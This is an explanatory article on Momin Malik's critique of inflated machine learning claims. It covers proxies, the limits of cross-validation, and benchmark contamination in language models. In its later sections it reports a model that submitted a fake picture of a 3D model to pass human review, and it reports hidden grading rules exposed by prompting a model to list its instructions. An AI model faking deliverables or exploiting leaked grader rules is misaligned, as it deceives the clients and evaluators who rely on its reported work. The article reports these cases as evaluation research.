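# Momin Malik on inflated claims about AI and language models

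## Who is Momin Malik, and what is his general objection?

Momin M. Malik is a data scientist at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital and medical research organisation, and a critic of the claims that researchers and companies make for machine learning. Machine learning means fitting a statistical model to data so that the model gives accurate outputs for new cases. It is used in spam filters, medical risk scores and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train large language models on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Malik's general objection is that a model can score well in its developers' tests and still not support the claims they make for it, because the score depends on earlier decisions about what to measure and how to model it, which the tests don't examine.

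Malik came to the subject through history, starting with a degree in history and science from Harvard. He then earned a master's in the social science of the internet at Oxford, followed by two more master's degrees at Carnegie Mellon, one of them in machine learning, and a doctorate there in societal computing. He told Grayson and Quin (2018), in *Get to Know Berkman Klein Fellow Momin Malik*, that the history of science had shown him places where scientific knowledge might have turned out differently if not for accident or politics. At the time, he was a data science fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Before joining Mayo, he also directed data science at Avant-garde Health, a Boston startup.

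Malik's public profiles list different current jobs. The University of Pennsylvania's staff profile, *Momin M. Malik, MSc, MS, PhD*, lists him as a senior data science analyst for AI ethics at Mayo's Center for Digital Health. So does *Momin M. Malik, PhD*, a profile from ICQCM, a research institute where he is a senior investigator. The Mayo Clinic lists him as an associate consultant in pediatric research and an assistant professor of biomedical informatics. Mayo's own page is the better evidence, and the analyst title is probably an earlier one. He is also a part-time lecturer at Pennsylvania, where he has taught linear modelling and critical data studies.

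At Mayo, he studies the gap between how medical AI performs in development and how it performs in the clinic. His work covers childhood asthma, celiac disease, congenital heart disease and diabetes. Part of this research is about monitoring models after hospitals start using them. If a model wrongly marks a child as healthy and nobody orders a test, the mistake goes unnoticed.

Malik has made his case in several forms. In April 2019, the Berkman Klein Center's *Can algorithms themselves be biased?* (2019) announced an essay in which he asked instead whether statistical models can marginalise people apart from any fault in the data. His fullest statement is *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (Malik, 2020), a long draft paper dated 29 February 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. He then wrote *Critical Technical Awakenings* (Malik and Malik, 2021), on how technical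 people come to question their own field, with Maya Malik of McGill University's School of Social Work. He also gave a podcast interview, Intelligent Machines + Medicine's *Ethical AI In Medicine with Dr. Momin Malik* (2023), dated 8 June 2023. The American Statistical Association's *Momin Malik*, a conference programme page, lists a short talk on 29 April 2026. He has also commented on social media.

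### What a test score measures

Suppose an employer wants to know which of its staff work together. It has calendars, door-pass records and message logs for 1,000 pairs of employees. It also has Bluetooth readings from their phones, and it labels a pair "working together" if the two phones spent at least ten minutes a day within two metres of each other. Developers fit a model that takes the calendars, door-pass records and messages and outputs that label. They fit it to 800 of the pairs, the training data, and hold back the other 200, the test set, to estimate how well the model will do on new cases.

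This method of judging a model by splitting the available data is called cross-validation. In a common version, the developers divide the 1,000 pairs into five groups of 200, hold out each group in turn, fit the model to the other four, and average the five scores.

If the average is 95%, the employer knows that the model is good at recovering which phones were near each other. But two people at neighbouring desks who never speak count as collaborators, while two people on different floors who talk by telephone all day do not. Working together is the construct here, meaning what one wants to know about but cannot measure directly. Nearness is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct. More rounds of cross-validation would not expose the difference, because every round checks the model against the same labels. Malik encountered a version of this problem in his own research.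 He told Grayson and Quin that scholars had used phone sensors to measure interaction, but the sensors recorded proximity.

Malik takes the terms from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and applies them broadly. Crime is a construct in his sense. Police and courts record arrests, reported offences and imprisonment, but none of these corresponds exactly to actual crime. Even a simple label like "cat" depends on a decision about purpose. His example is a 1904 illustration of *Dinictis*, an extinct animal that looked much like a cat but belonged to another family. A zoologist sorting pictures by ancestry would exclude it, while someone collecting pictures that people would see as cats would include it.

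### Four choices

Anyone who uses machine learning in the ordinary way has already made four choices, on Malik's account, usually without noticing:

1. quantitative analysis over qualitative analysis;
2. models based on probability over other mathematical models or simulations;
3. prediction over explanation;
4. cross-validation over stronger tests of how well a model performs.

The choice to quantify comes first and has the greatest drawbacks. Malik borrows an example from the evaluation researcher Michael Quinn Patton, whose granddaughter's hospital records gave her weight, her health scores and the length of the labour, but nothing about why her parents chose her name or what her birth meant to them. Malik grants that such records are the right tool for tracking trends across thousands of births. But anyone who works only from them gives up studying meaning and has to rely on proxies for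 everything that does not come as a number.

He also makes a political objection, which is more open to dispute, that relying on numbers can push aside what people know from their own lives. He asks why statistics, and not the experience of the people concerned, should settle whether policing is biased. Yet it took quantitative work to uncover one of his best examples of a bad proxy. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that a model in use at a large healthcare company gave Black patients lower priority for care than equally sick patients who were not Black. Its developers had used the cost of care as a proxy for illness, and less money is spent on Black patients. Malik allows for such uses of measurement, and his complaint is strongest where an institution demands figures from people before it will listen to them.

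The second choice, probability models, represents the world as a table in which each row is a fixed thing and each column is one of its properties. Malik takes this point from the sociologist Andrew Abbott, who observed that much social theory rejects this picture because, in such theory, the meaning of an event depends on where it falls in a story. Probability models also rely on typical values for groups, which becomes important when an institution uses the models to judge individuals. Malik writes that one alternative, simulating how people interact, can help a researcher develop a theory, but he acknowledges that it is nearly useless for predicting a specific real event.

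With the third choice, the modeller stops asking why something happens. A statistician fitting an equation traditionally cares about its coefficients, the numbers that describe how each input relates to the outcome. Someone using the same equation for machine learning may care only about its outputs and accept any correlation that improves them. Malik cites a demonstration by the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Jann Spiess, who applied one standard method for selecting variables to several random subsets of an American housing survey. The method picked very different variables each time, but the resulting models predicted equally well. Anyone who took one of those lists as an explanation of what drives house values would have been misled, and a policy based on it might fail. Correlations can also stop holding when circumstances change or when people react to the model.

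The last choice, reliance on cross-validation, carries the risk that the measured error comes out lower than the true error on new cases.

The order matters because the four form what Malik calls a "chain of custody". The value of a cross-validation result depends on how the model was set up, which depends on how the world was divided into rows and columns, which depends on the measurements. Fixing a later step therefore doesn't fix a fault in an earlier one. For example, the healthcare model's developers could have tested it perfectly on fresh data from new hospitals and confirmed that it predicted costs, but the earlier fault would have remained.

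A single step can also contain several faults. Malik's example is Google Ngrams, a service that counts how often words appear in scanned books. The scanning software misread the old long "s" as an "f" across more than a century of print. The collection also holds only one copy of each book, so a bestseller affects the counts no more than a book that sold nothing, which makes them a poor guide to a word's popularity. Researchers nonetheless used the counts early on to measure censorship in Nazi Germany, and a later critic found too little information about the books in the collection to support their conclusion.

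In the hierarchy, a good score doesn't establish that the measurement beneath it is sound, but the measurement isn't necessarily bad, and an early fault may do little damage. If the labels for a spam filter come from users' own clicks on "spam", for example, the proxy is nearly the same as the construct, and little is lost. Malik compares a proxy to the visible tip of an iceberg and accepts that predicting the tip will sometimes be enough. He also thinks it is often fair for modellers to leave the quality of the labels to whoever supplied them. He objects when they forget to mention that they have done so, or when they made up the labels themselves.

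Malik has two answers to the possible objection that none of this matters so long as people can act on a model's outputs and succeed. The first is that a model may predict very well how an ignorant annotator would label a case and still support no conclusion about the case itself. The second, from the sociology of economics, is that a model can succeed because people change the world to fit it. When traders price options by the Black-Scholes formula, they bring market prices closer to the formula, whether or not it was accurate before. The strongest version of this idea is that models only ever work by changing the world. Malik describes that version without committing himself to it, and uses the idea chiefly as a source of explanations that researchers can check.

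### What he does not claim

Malik's objection is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The limitations he lists arise from using machine learning alone, and he calls them "more a cultural problem among people who do machine learning" than defects of the method. He leaves most problems with data to other writers. He also does not think the alternatives are better when used alone. He notes that ethnographers have served colonial rule and that qualitative findings are hard to extend to large populations.

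Malik thinks researchers should choose methods to suit their purpose. They should use qualitative work to understand what something means to people, and statistics to understand the process that produced some data and how uncertain the answer is. If they need strong guarantees that a result will hold elsewhere, they should run an experiment or validate the result in another way. He says machine learning with cross-validation is "very likely the appropriate approach" for trying out the design of a system that detects or sorts things by a given scheme, particularly if the people it affects helped to draw up the scheme. He thinks older methods neglected this enormous range of problems. He told Grayson and Quin that he was helping to sort a nonprofit's grants into categories this way at the Berkman Klein Center.

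Malik's preferred remedy is to combine methods in sequence. Qualitative researchers would help frame the project and design the labels before anyone fits a model. The people the model describes could veto its purpose. Real-world tests would come before any strong claim about performance.

His example of the last of these comes from medicine. In 2002, researchers built a model that scored breast cancer risk from patterns of gene activity, using data from only 98 people. A later trial, published in 2016, enrolled 6,693 patients at 112 institutions in nine European countries and compared the model's score with doctors' ordinary assessment of risk. When the two agreed, treatment followed from them. In the 2,142 cases where they disagreed, the trial randomly determined whether the patient received chemotherapy. Malik concludes that the model is useful as a second check on patients whom doctors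 have already placed at high risk, and that about 46% of those patients could avoid chemotherapy unlikely to help them. Cross-validation could not have shown that the model should be used this way. The trial came more than a decade after the model, so meeting his standard can take years.

He has less to offer on the other half of the remedy, which is to combine qualitative research with machine learning. He admits that there was little work on how to do this systematically, and that either method can take a lifetime to master. In 2020 this was more a research programme than a procedure a team could follow.

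### Arguing from inside the field

The *Hierarchy* is written for an unusual mixture of readers. Its early pages draw on anthropology and sociology, and its last part derives a statistical result for people who build models. Malik and Malik help to explain why he writes this way in a paper for *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*. They start from a 1997 essay by Philip Agre, an artificial intelligence researcher who called for a "critical technical practice", in which people continue doing technical work while questioning the assumptions behind it. Agre had been so thoroughly trained to look for mechanisms that he read every other discipline as a description of one. He began to "wake up" when he stopped translating those disciplines into mechanisms and learned them on their own terms.

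Malik and Malik present two other accounts alongside his. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist, oversaw at least ten educational technology projects for Microsoft in India over five years and found that no device made up for a lack of good teachers. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of mass surveillance shook Phil Rogaway, a cryptographer, who took them as a sign that his field had failed at its basic purpose. Most of Rogaway's colleagues thought the disclosures had nothing to do with them. Malik and Malik conclude from such contrasts that evidence alone does not change a technical person's outlook. Following the education theorist Jack Mezirow, they argue that people must also reflect on the assumptions they use to interpret the evidence.

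Three memoirs by people who changed their minds are weak evidence for a theory of why others do not, and Malik and Malik acknowledge that none of the three memoirists explains what set him apart from his peers. In the paper, Malik and Malik also go well beyond the *Hierarchy* by asking technical workers to give up the belief that quantitative knowledge ranks above other kinds, and to adopt an ethics of care drawn from Black feminist thought. A reader can decline to do either and still accept that a proxy for illness is different from the illness itself.

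The paper's practical advice bears more directly on Malik's own method. Malik and Malik warn against two traps. One is an incomplete awakening, in which a technologist learns to respect sociology but still gives no weight to what people outside universities know. The other is abandoning technical work out of disillusionment. They want people with technical training to stay, because they can put criticism in "internal" terms that colleagues will understand and can use their standing to bring others into decisions about technology. Malik offered this kind of criticism in an April 2026 talk, where he proposed evaluating machine learning classifiers with the methods that biostatisticians already use for diagnostic tests.

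## Why does he think test scores overstate what a model can do?

Reliance on cross-validation is the last of Malik's four choices and the only one he treats mathematically. Machine learning researchers can set aside most questions about whether a model describes the world correctly if they can show that it works on new cases. In published research they almost always use cross-validation to show this, so if cross-validation overstates performance, the usual defence of the models fails. Malik sees three threats to cross-validation: researchers leave failures unpublished, they reuse the same test data, and the test cases can depend on the training cases.

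### Unpublished failures and reused tests

If twenty teams try to forecast elections from social media posts and only the luckiest one publishes, readers will think the method works. Malik takes this point from Daniel Gayo-Avello, who observed that published "predictions" from social media were claims, made after the event, that somebody could have predicted it. Failures rarely appeared in print. Machine learning papers often omit significance tests, but they still have this problem, because anyone who makes enough comparisons will find some correlations by chance. Malik suggests that researchers register their plans in advance, as researchers in some other fields do.

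Test data can also become less reliable with reuse. Each time developers score changes to a model on the test set and keep whichever did better, they fit the model a little more closely to the quirks of that set. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, guards against this with two test sets. Contestants see their ranking on the first, the public leaderboard, throughout the competition, but a private leaderboard based on the second decides who wins. Malik cites Greg Park, a contestant who climbed the public leaderboard by submitting many entries while unknowingly falling on the private one.

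Researchers may share a benchmark for years without such a second set. Malik calls common tests "incredibly important" for fair comparison, but he thinks that after some point further improvements may be overfitting, meaning the model has learned accidents of the data. Statisticians can correct for multiple attempts if they know how many there were, but nobody knows that number for a public benchmark.

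The winner's score can overstate performance much more on a short test than on a long one. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) gives an upper limit on how far that score can exceed the true performance of the best candidate. If M candidates all take the same test, the limit is (M−1)/M times the square root of the summed variances of their scores. For eight candidates that each get about half the questions right, the limit is about 15 percentage points with 64 questions and 1.5 points with 6,400. The formula covers a choice among fixed candidates, and the overstatement can be larger when developers redesign a model after every score.

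Malik asks researchers to be more honest about how much overfitting has probably occurred. He rejects the purist rule of using each test set once and abandoning the project if the score is too low. He considers it too wasteful, since holding data back already wastes some of it.

### When test cases depend on training cases

Malik focuses mostly on the third threat, which he thought had "received no systematic attention". One of his examples is activity recognition, in which a model uses data from body-worn sensors to tell whether someone is walking, sitting or climbing stairs. Each volunteer supplies many short stretches of data. If developers split these at random, the same person's walking data can end up in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by learning how that person walks. Nils Hammerla and Thomas Plötz reported a case in which accuracy fell from over 95%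 to about 78% once the developers tested the model only on people whose data it hadn't been trained on.

The same fault appears in work on identifying drones by their radio signals, where researchers cut each recording into many segments. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) points out that randomly splitting these segments into training and test sets measures how well the model fits recordings it has partly seen. The reliability of the estimate depends on the number of independent recordings, however many segments they yield.

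When data is ordered in time, splitting it randomly into training and test sets may let a model use Monday and Wednesday to work out Tuesday, which one critic called "time-traveling". In simulations that Malik cites, testing the model only on later data estimated its error well, while random splits gave error rates about half as high.

To put these cases in one framework, Malik uses a quantity from statistics called optimism, the amount by which a measured error falls short of the true error on new data. When error means the average squared difference between outcomes and outputs, the formula is:

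optimism = (2/n) tr Cov(Y, Ŷ)

Here n is the number of cases, Y is the list of outcomes in the data, and Ŷ (pronounced "Y-hat") is the list of the model's outputs for the same cases. Cov(Y, Ŷ) is a table of covariances, which measure how much each outcome and each output would rise and fall together if one repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh data. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal of that table, which holds the covariance between each outcome and the output for the same case. Dividing by n gives the average per case. The 2 comes from the term −2yŷ in the squared difference (y − ŷ)².

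A model that memorises its training data and repeats each outcome back has a training error of zero. If the random noise in the outcomes has a variance of 1, the covariance between each outcome and its prediction is also 1, so the optimism is 2. The true error on fresh outcomes for the same inputs is therefore 2, half from the old noise that the model memorised and half from the new noise.

Statisticians normally apply this formula to the training error. Developers hold back a test set because its outcomes should have no covariance with the model's outputs. Malik works out what happens when there is covariance, which he describes as "a simple but novel extension".

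### A worked example

Malik's example has 100 training points along a curve and 100 test points at the same positions. The model is an ordinary linear regression that adds together 21 polynomial features (a constant and 20 increasingly wiggly curves). The noise has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between any two points, even when one is in the training set and the other in the test set. The expected errors are as follows.

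| Where the error is measured | Noise | Variation in the fitted curve | Optimism | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 1 | 0.605 | −1.21 | 0.395 |
| Test set | 1 | 0.605 | −1.00 | 0.605 |
| New data | 1 | 0.605 | 0 | 1.605 |

The developers would report an error of 0.605, but the true error is 1.605. The difference comes from the correlation of 0.5 between every pair of points. Noise with this correlation is equivalent to one random shift that moves all the points up or down together, with a variance of 0.5, plus separate noise at each point, also with a variance of 0.5. The regression absorbs the shift into its constant, and the test points have the same shift, so its outputs fit them well. A new set of data has a different shift. The model is then wrong by both the old shift and the new one, and each adds 0.5 to the error.

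A hospital scanner that reads slightly high would have this effect. Testing the model on other patients at the same hospital won't reveal the problem, however the developers divide the records, because those patients go through the same scanner. Malik shows that no cross-validation scheme gives the right answer with this kind of correlation, so the developers have to collect data somewhere else.

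His 10,000 simulated runs matched the calculation. The most common true error was only a little higher than the test error, but a minority of runs had a much higher true error, which pulled the average up. A developer could therefore make the mistake several times before it led to a large gap between the two.

The example proves that the mechanism exists, but it can't show how large the effect usually is. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair of points is strong and unusually uniform, and Malik calls the example fairly narrow. He concedes in a footnote that the right test depends on the intended use. If the aim is to fill gaps in an existing record, a random split doesn't overstate performance, because the model can use neighbouring values in the real task too. By the same reasoning, 0.605 would be the right figure for a hospital that used the model only on its own patients with its own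 scanner.

### Faults that no split can reveal

Malik also discusses problems that arise before cross-validation. Researchers who built models to infer people's politics from their Twitter accounts usually tested the models on people whose politics were easy to see. When Raviv Cohen and Derek Ruths used a more representative sample in 2013, accuracy fell from over 90% to barely 65%.

Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu levels from internet searches, failed after launch even though its developers had split the data properly, fitting the model to earlier periods and testing it on later ones. The model relied on searches related to winter, and its data contained no period in which winter and flu did not coincide. David Lazer and colleagues described the failure as overfitting. Malik thinks it is more a lesson about relying on correlations without knowing their causes.

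His current work applies this reasoning to medicine. According to the Mayo Clinic's summary of his research, much of the evidence for healthcare AI comes from proof-of-concept studies, and under current standards it can be easy to show strong performance in development. Such studies can't establish whether a model will help patients. Malik's work includes measuring the uncertainty in a model's results and calculating how many patients a test needs. He also studies how the coverage and detail of health records for children with asthma vary with the children's social and economic circumstances.

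Sports medicine shows how thin the evidence can be. *The Application of Machine Learning in Sports Medicine*, a review of the field, found that 96% of studies relied mainly on internal validation, most often cross-validation. Only two aimed to test an existing model on new patients. Both found acceptable performance, although one model's calibration (how well its predicted risks matched actual outcomes) got worse. Two studies are too few to show that the other models work, but a model that hasn't been tested on new patients may still work on them.

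### Language models and leaked tests

Applying this argument to language model benchmarks goes beyond Malik's 2020 paper. He does mention in passing that developers can "contaminate" an evaluation by failing to keep the test set separate, which is the most important problem for these benchmarks. Keeping it separate is difficult when the training data include much of the public web, because benchmark questions and answers are on the web too. In terms of his formula, a leaked question is an extreme case of dependence between test outcomes and model outputs.

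*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for such leaks in four publicly available base models, which are language models that have had only the first stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep generating text after it had answered. Some models then produced other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of this was in the input. One model reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble", from the original. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched the original, apart from capitals and spacing.

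They found that 96% of the programming problems in a benchmark called HumanEval had leaked to ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, as had 80% of the school mathematics problems in another benchmark, GSM8K. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and under 1%. The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points, Tencent's 1.3 and Xiaomi's 5.0.

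These adjusted scores are not estimates of true ability, because a model might have solved some leaked questions without having seen them. The strict matching rule could also miss leaks in which the wording had changed. But the differences between models are large enough to weaken any general claim that benchmark scores are sound, or that they are worthless.

Leaks may also affect agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The task doesn't specify the range of each voice, but when the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to list its instructions, the output included all four ranges that the hidden grading test would check. In ordinary attempts at the benchmark, an automatic judge found signs of hidden rules in the model's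 output on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

The researchers also repeated a test that alters the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar coding tasks. Kimi's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of that drop may be only because the altered tasks are harder, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the vocal ranges.

Even a benchmark without leaks may measure the wrong thing, which was Malik's earlier objection. A high score on school mathematics problems supports a claim about school mathematics, but extending that claim to "reasoning" requires further argument. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and concluded that very few rigorously evaluate the abilities they are supposed to measure.

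### Fresh questions and real work

Research on reused test sets has found less overfitting than Malik's second threat might suggest. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and private leaderboards of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, which suggests that Greg Park's experience was unusual.

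In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for a benchmark that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order, and improvements on the old images carried over to the new ones. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of the fall to a bias in how the new images were chosen, leaving only about 3.6 points unexplained.

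These results are evidence against the idea that years of reuse had made progress on benchmarks illusory. They are less relevant to dependence, because Kaggle's private test set often comes from the same source as its public one and so can share the kind of shift that hid the missing 1.0 in Malik's example. They also don't rule out test questions leaking into language models' training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match GSM8K. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting.

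Longer and more realistic tasks give stronger evidence that the progress is real. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled human. In March 2025, the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour. On METR's original set of tasks, that figure doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving quickly but becoming harder to measure.

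The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In March 2026, when models had nearly exhausted METR's older tasks, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave one model a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

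METR's horizons also come from tasks whose answers software can check. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can take over any job for 12 hours.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to the real-world testing that Malik wants. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare an AI agent's work on each project with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026.

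Part of that rise comes from using the models better. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the July 2026 evaluation, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the higher figure. A second agent now inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, against $50 for the other models. The score therefore measures the whole system, not just the model, but a client who could buy that system would get the benefit.

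The organisers of the same evaluation tried AI reviewers in place of people, but the AI reviewers were a bad proxy and overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model file.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities. A high rank on the index was a poor guide to whether Epoch could hand the work over to a model.

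Forecasting contests, such as those on the website Metaculus, prevent leaked answers most directly, because training data can't contain events that haven't happened. Malik's third threat can still apply to them. Several questions may depend on the same war or election, so one correct judgment earns points on all of them. The contest then contains fewer independent tests than questions.

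## What does he say about "learning", "prediction" and "understanding", and does it apply to language models?

In machine learning, a "prediction" is often about something that has already happened, unlike a question on a forecasting site. Malik thinks that this word and several others make models sound more capable than their methods show. He makes most of these remarks in the part of the *Hierarchy* about choosing prediction over explanation.

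### Learning as optimisation

Malik writes that "learning" in machine learning is "now a metaphor for optimization". Optimisation here means adjusting the numbers inside a model, called weights, until its error is as small as possible. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, and a training case has an input of 2 and an outcome of 6. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. A standard procedure calculates how changing the weight would change the error, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. With a step size of 0.1, the weight becomes 2.6, the output 5.2 and the squared error 0.64. More steps bring the weight close to 3. In the first stage of training a language model, developers run this kind of procedure on billions of weights, and the error depends on how much probability the model gave to the piece of text that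 came next.

Early machine learning researchers meant "learning" more literally, and wanted to understand how minds learn. From the 1980s, some of them used statistical models to imitate one aspect of learning, improvement with "experience", which in practice came to mean data. Their approach worked where others had failed, and it took over the field. Malik thinks the result has almost nothing in common with learning as a social and cultural process, and is only loosely analogous to what cognitive scientists study.

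Someone who has learned a subject usually knows something true about it, but a model can improve without such knowledge. Malik gives the example of astrology. If a model fitted to the positions of the planets reliably gave accurate outputs for new people, there would be no reason within machine learning to reject it.

He also objects to saying that a model "interprets" a correlation. Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine learning researcher, had compared reliance on non-causal correlations to superstition, in which associations "may be misinterpreted as causal". Malik shares this worry but points out that the model only uses the correlation and doesn't interpret it. If a hospital manager then reads the output as causal, the mistake is the manager's, and a more accurate model won't correct it.

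### Predictions of the past

Physicists often use "prediction" for a surprising consequence of a theory, such as general relativity's implication that gravity bends light. In machine learning papers, it typically means a model's output on a case whose outcome is already in the data. Malik extends Gayo-Avello's complaint about election forecasts to supervised learning, the fitting of models to labelled examples, which makes up most machine learning research. The complaint applies until someone uses the system successfully on new cases. Malik keeps the word "prediction" for readability but asks readers to imagine scare quotes around it.

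His most striking example comes from Argentina, where a conservative politician who opposed a bill to legalise abortion praised a system that used public databases and Microsoft's Azure service. The politician said it could use names and addresses to show, five or six years ahead, which girl was "86% predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy. At best, such a score would mean that about 86 in every 100 girls with similar records had become pregnant. It wouldn't explain the pregnancies or show that they would still happen if the girls' schooling or income changed. Malik objects that this false certainty lent support to a political programme. The remark shows that people can take "prediction" to mean much more than correlation, though one example can't show how common the mistake is.

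A model can even predict better because it is wrong, a result Malik takes from the statistician Galit Shmueli. Suppose two unrelated factors both affect an outcome, the factors and the noise each have a variance of 1, and the second factor's coefficient is only 0.1. Leaving out the second factor adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the expected squared error. Including it means estimating its coefficient from limited data, which adds roughly 1/n, where n is the number of cases. With 50 cases that is 0.02, so the model that omits a real cause predicts better, though the true model does better above about 100 cases. Like the housing survey, this is a reason not to read causes into a model that predicts well, and Malik is wary of machine learning papers with titles that begin "Understanding" or "Explaining".

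Some decisions can be made without knowing causes. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, but not why. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2015 that many policy decisions are "umbrella problems" of this kind, and Malik accepts that a legitimate version of the argument exists. Breiman, a statistician who championed predictive modelling, had earlier given speech recognition and detecting toxic chemicals as examples. In *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, Grote and Buchholz defend using purely predictive models to guide public health policy under certain conditions.

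Acting on a prediction about people can change what happens to them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats a prediction system in use as a policy intervention. If a hospital sends nurses to the patients with the highest risk scores, some of those patients will stay well because of the visits. The correlation between score and illness then weakens, and the hospital needs to know what effect the visits had.

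### District N

People often respond to such problems by using a model they can read. Malik answers with a story Breiman told about his own work. In the late 1970s, Breiman analysed delays in criminal cases in state courts. He fitted a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, to the time between arraignment and sentencing. One question was whether the case came from District N, where delays were longer. Breiman showed the tree to a group of Colorado judges and made no comment on that branch. On the way out, he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

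Malik grants that the judge may have been right that the district was slow by choice, but says the tree was not a valid way to reach that conclusion. District N might have had fewer staff or harder cases, and the tree could have produced the same outputs by using the district's name as a stand-in for either. Testing the judge's conclusion would have required estimating the district's effect after allowing for differences such as resources.

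Explaining how a model produces its outputs therefore doesn't explain why things happen. For important decisions, Malik prefers a readable model to an opaque one with a second model attached to explain it. But he thinks readability has its own danger, which he calls "the illusion of engagement". People can see the variables and feel they have examined the decision. A modeller might also choose a model that uses postal codes over one that uses race because it looks more acceptable, even where postal code is an almost perfect substitute for race.

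Malik does see one advantage in readable models. If a judge objects that a branch makes no causal sense, the modeller can explain that the tree contains only correlations. If the judge then rejects the tree, the modeller has learned that the job needed a causal model. This depends on somebody starting that conversation, and Breiman, by his own account, let the remark pass.

### What he has said about language models

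Malik's clearest statement on language systems is a 2020 footnote about word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A model produces them by filling in missing words, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. Malik writes that embeddings "work fascinatingly well" for many language tasks but have key limitations as evidence of "actually understanding language". One study he cites, by Tom McCoy and colleagues, tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another. The models often relied on shared words, so they could treat "the doctor paid the actor" as following from "the doctor was paid by the actor".

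The footnote describes specific failures in the models of 2019, and later models don't necessarily share them. It isn't an argument that no language model could ever understand anything.

In the same paper he endorses the related criticism that image recognition can't grasp the context of famous photographs of racial segregation, because that context isn't in the pixels. The criticism was sound for systems that only matched pixels to labels, but it is weaker for models trained on both pictures and text, because articles about a photograph can supply the missing context.

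Malik has apparently published nothing substantial of his own about language models since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The closest is *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a paper he wrote with 18 other researchers, which provides a 32-item checklist for scientific studies that use a machine learning model's performance as evidence. *REFORMS* warns that hype about commercial AI may spread to science. A footnote adds that proprietary foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) can give different outputs to the same input and can change without adequate notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. *REFORMS* leaves authors and referees to decide whether the checklist is useful for such models. The footnote does not discuss whether the models understand language, and a consensus text is weak evidence of what any one of its authors thinks.

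### Does the vocabulary argument fit present models?

Francis Hunger goes much further than Malik. In *Unhype Artificial ‘Intelligence’!* (2023), he argues that machines "do not learn anything", because learning requires experience, reflection and a self that can have them, whereas training only tests and adjusts parameters. He would replace "artificial intelligence" with "automated pattern recognition", and "machine learning" with "machine conditioning". His best argument is a substitution test. A headline asking whether AI can be creative sounds reasonable, but the same headline about statistics sounds absurd, although both could describe the same system. He adds that human verbs also hide the people who built the system and set it running.

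The substitution test shows that the words affect how a claim sounds, but it can't show whether the claim is true. The argument also depends heavily on Hunger's definition of learning. Biologists say that sea slugs learn to ignore a harmless touch, and few of them mean that the slug has reflected on it. "Conditioning" also comes from the psychology of animal learning, and Hunger concedes that his list has problems too.

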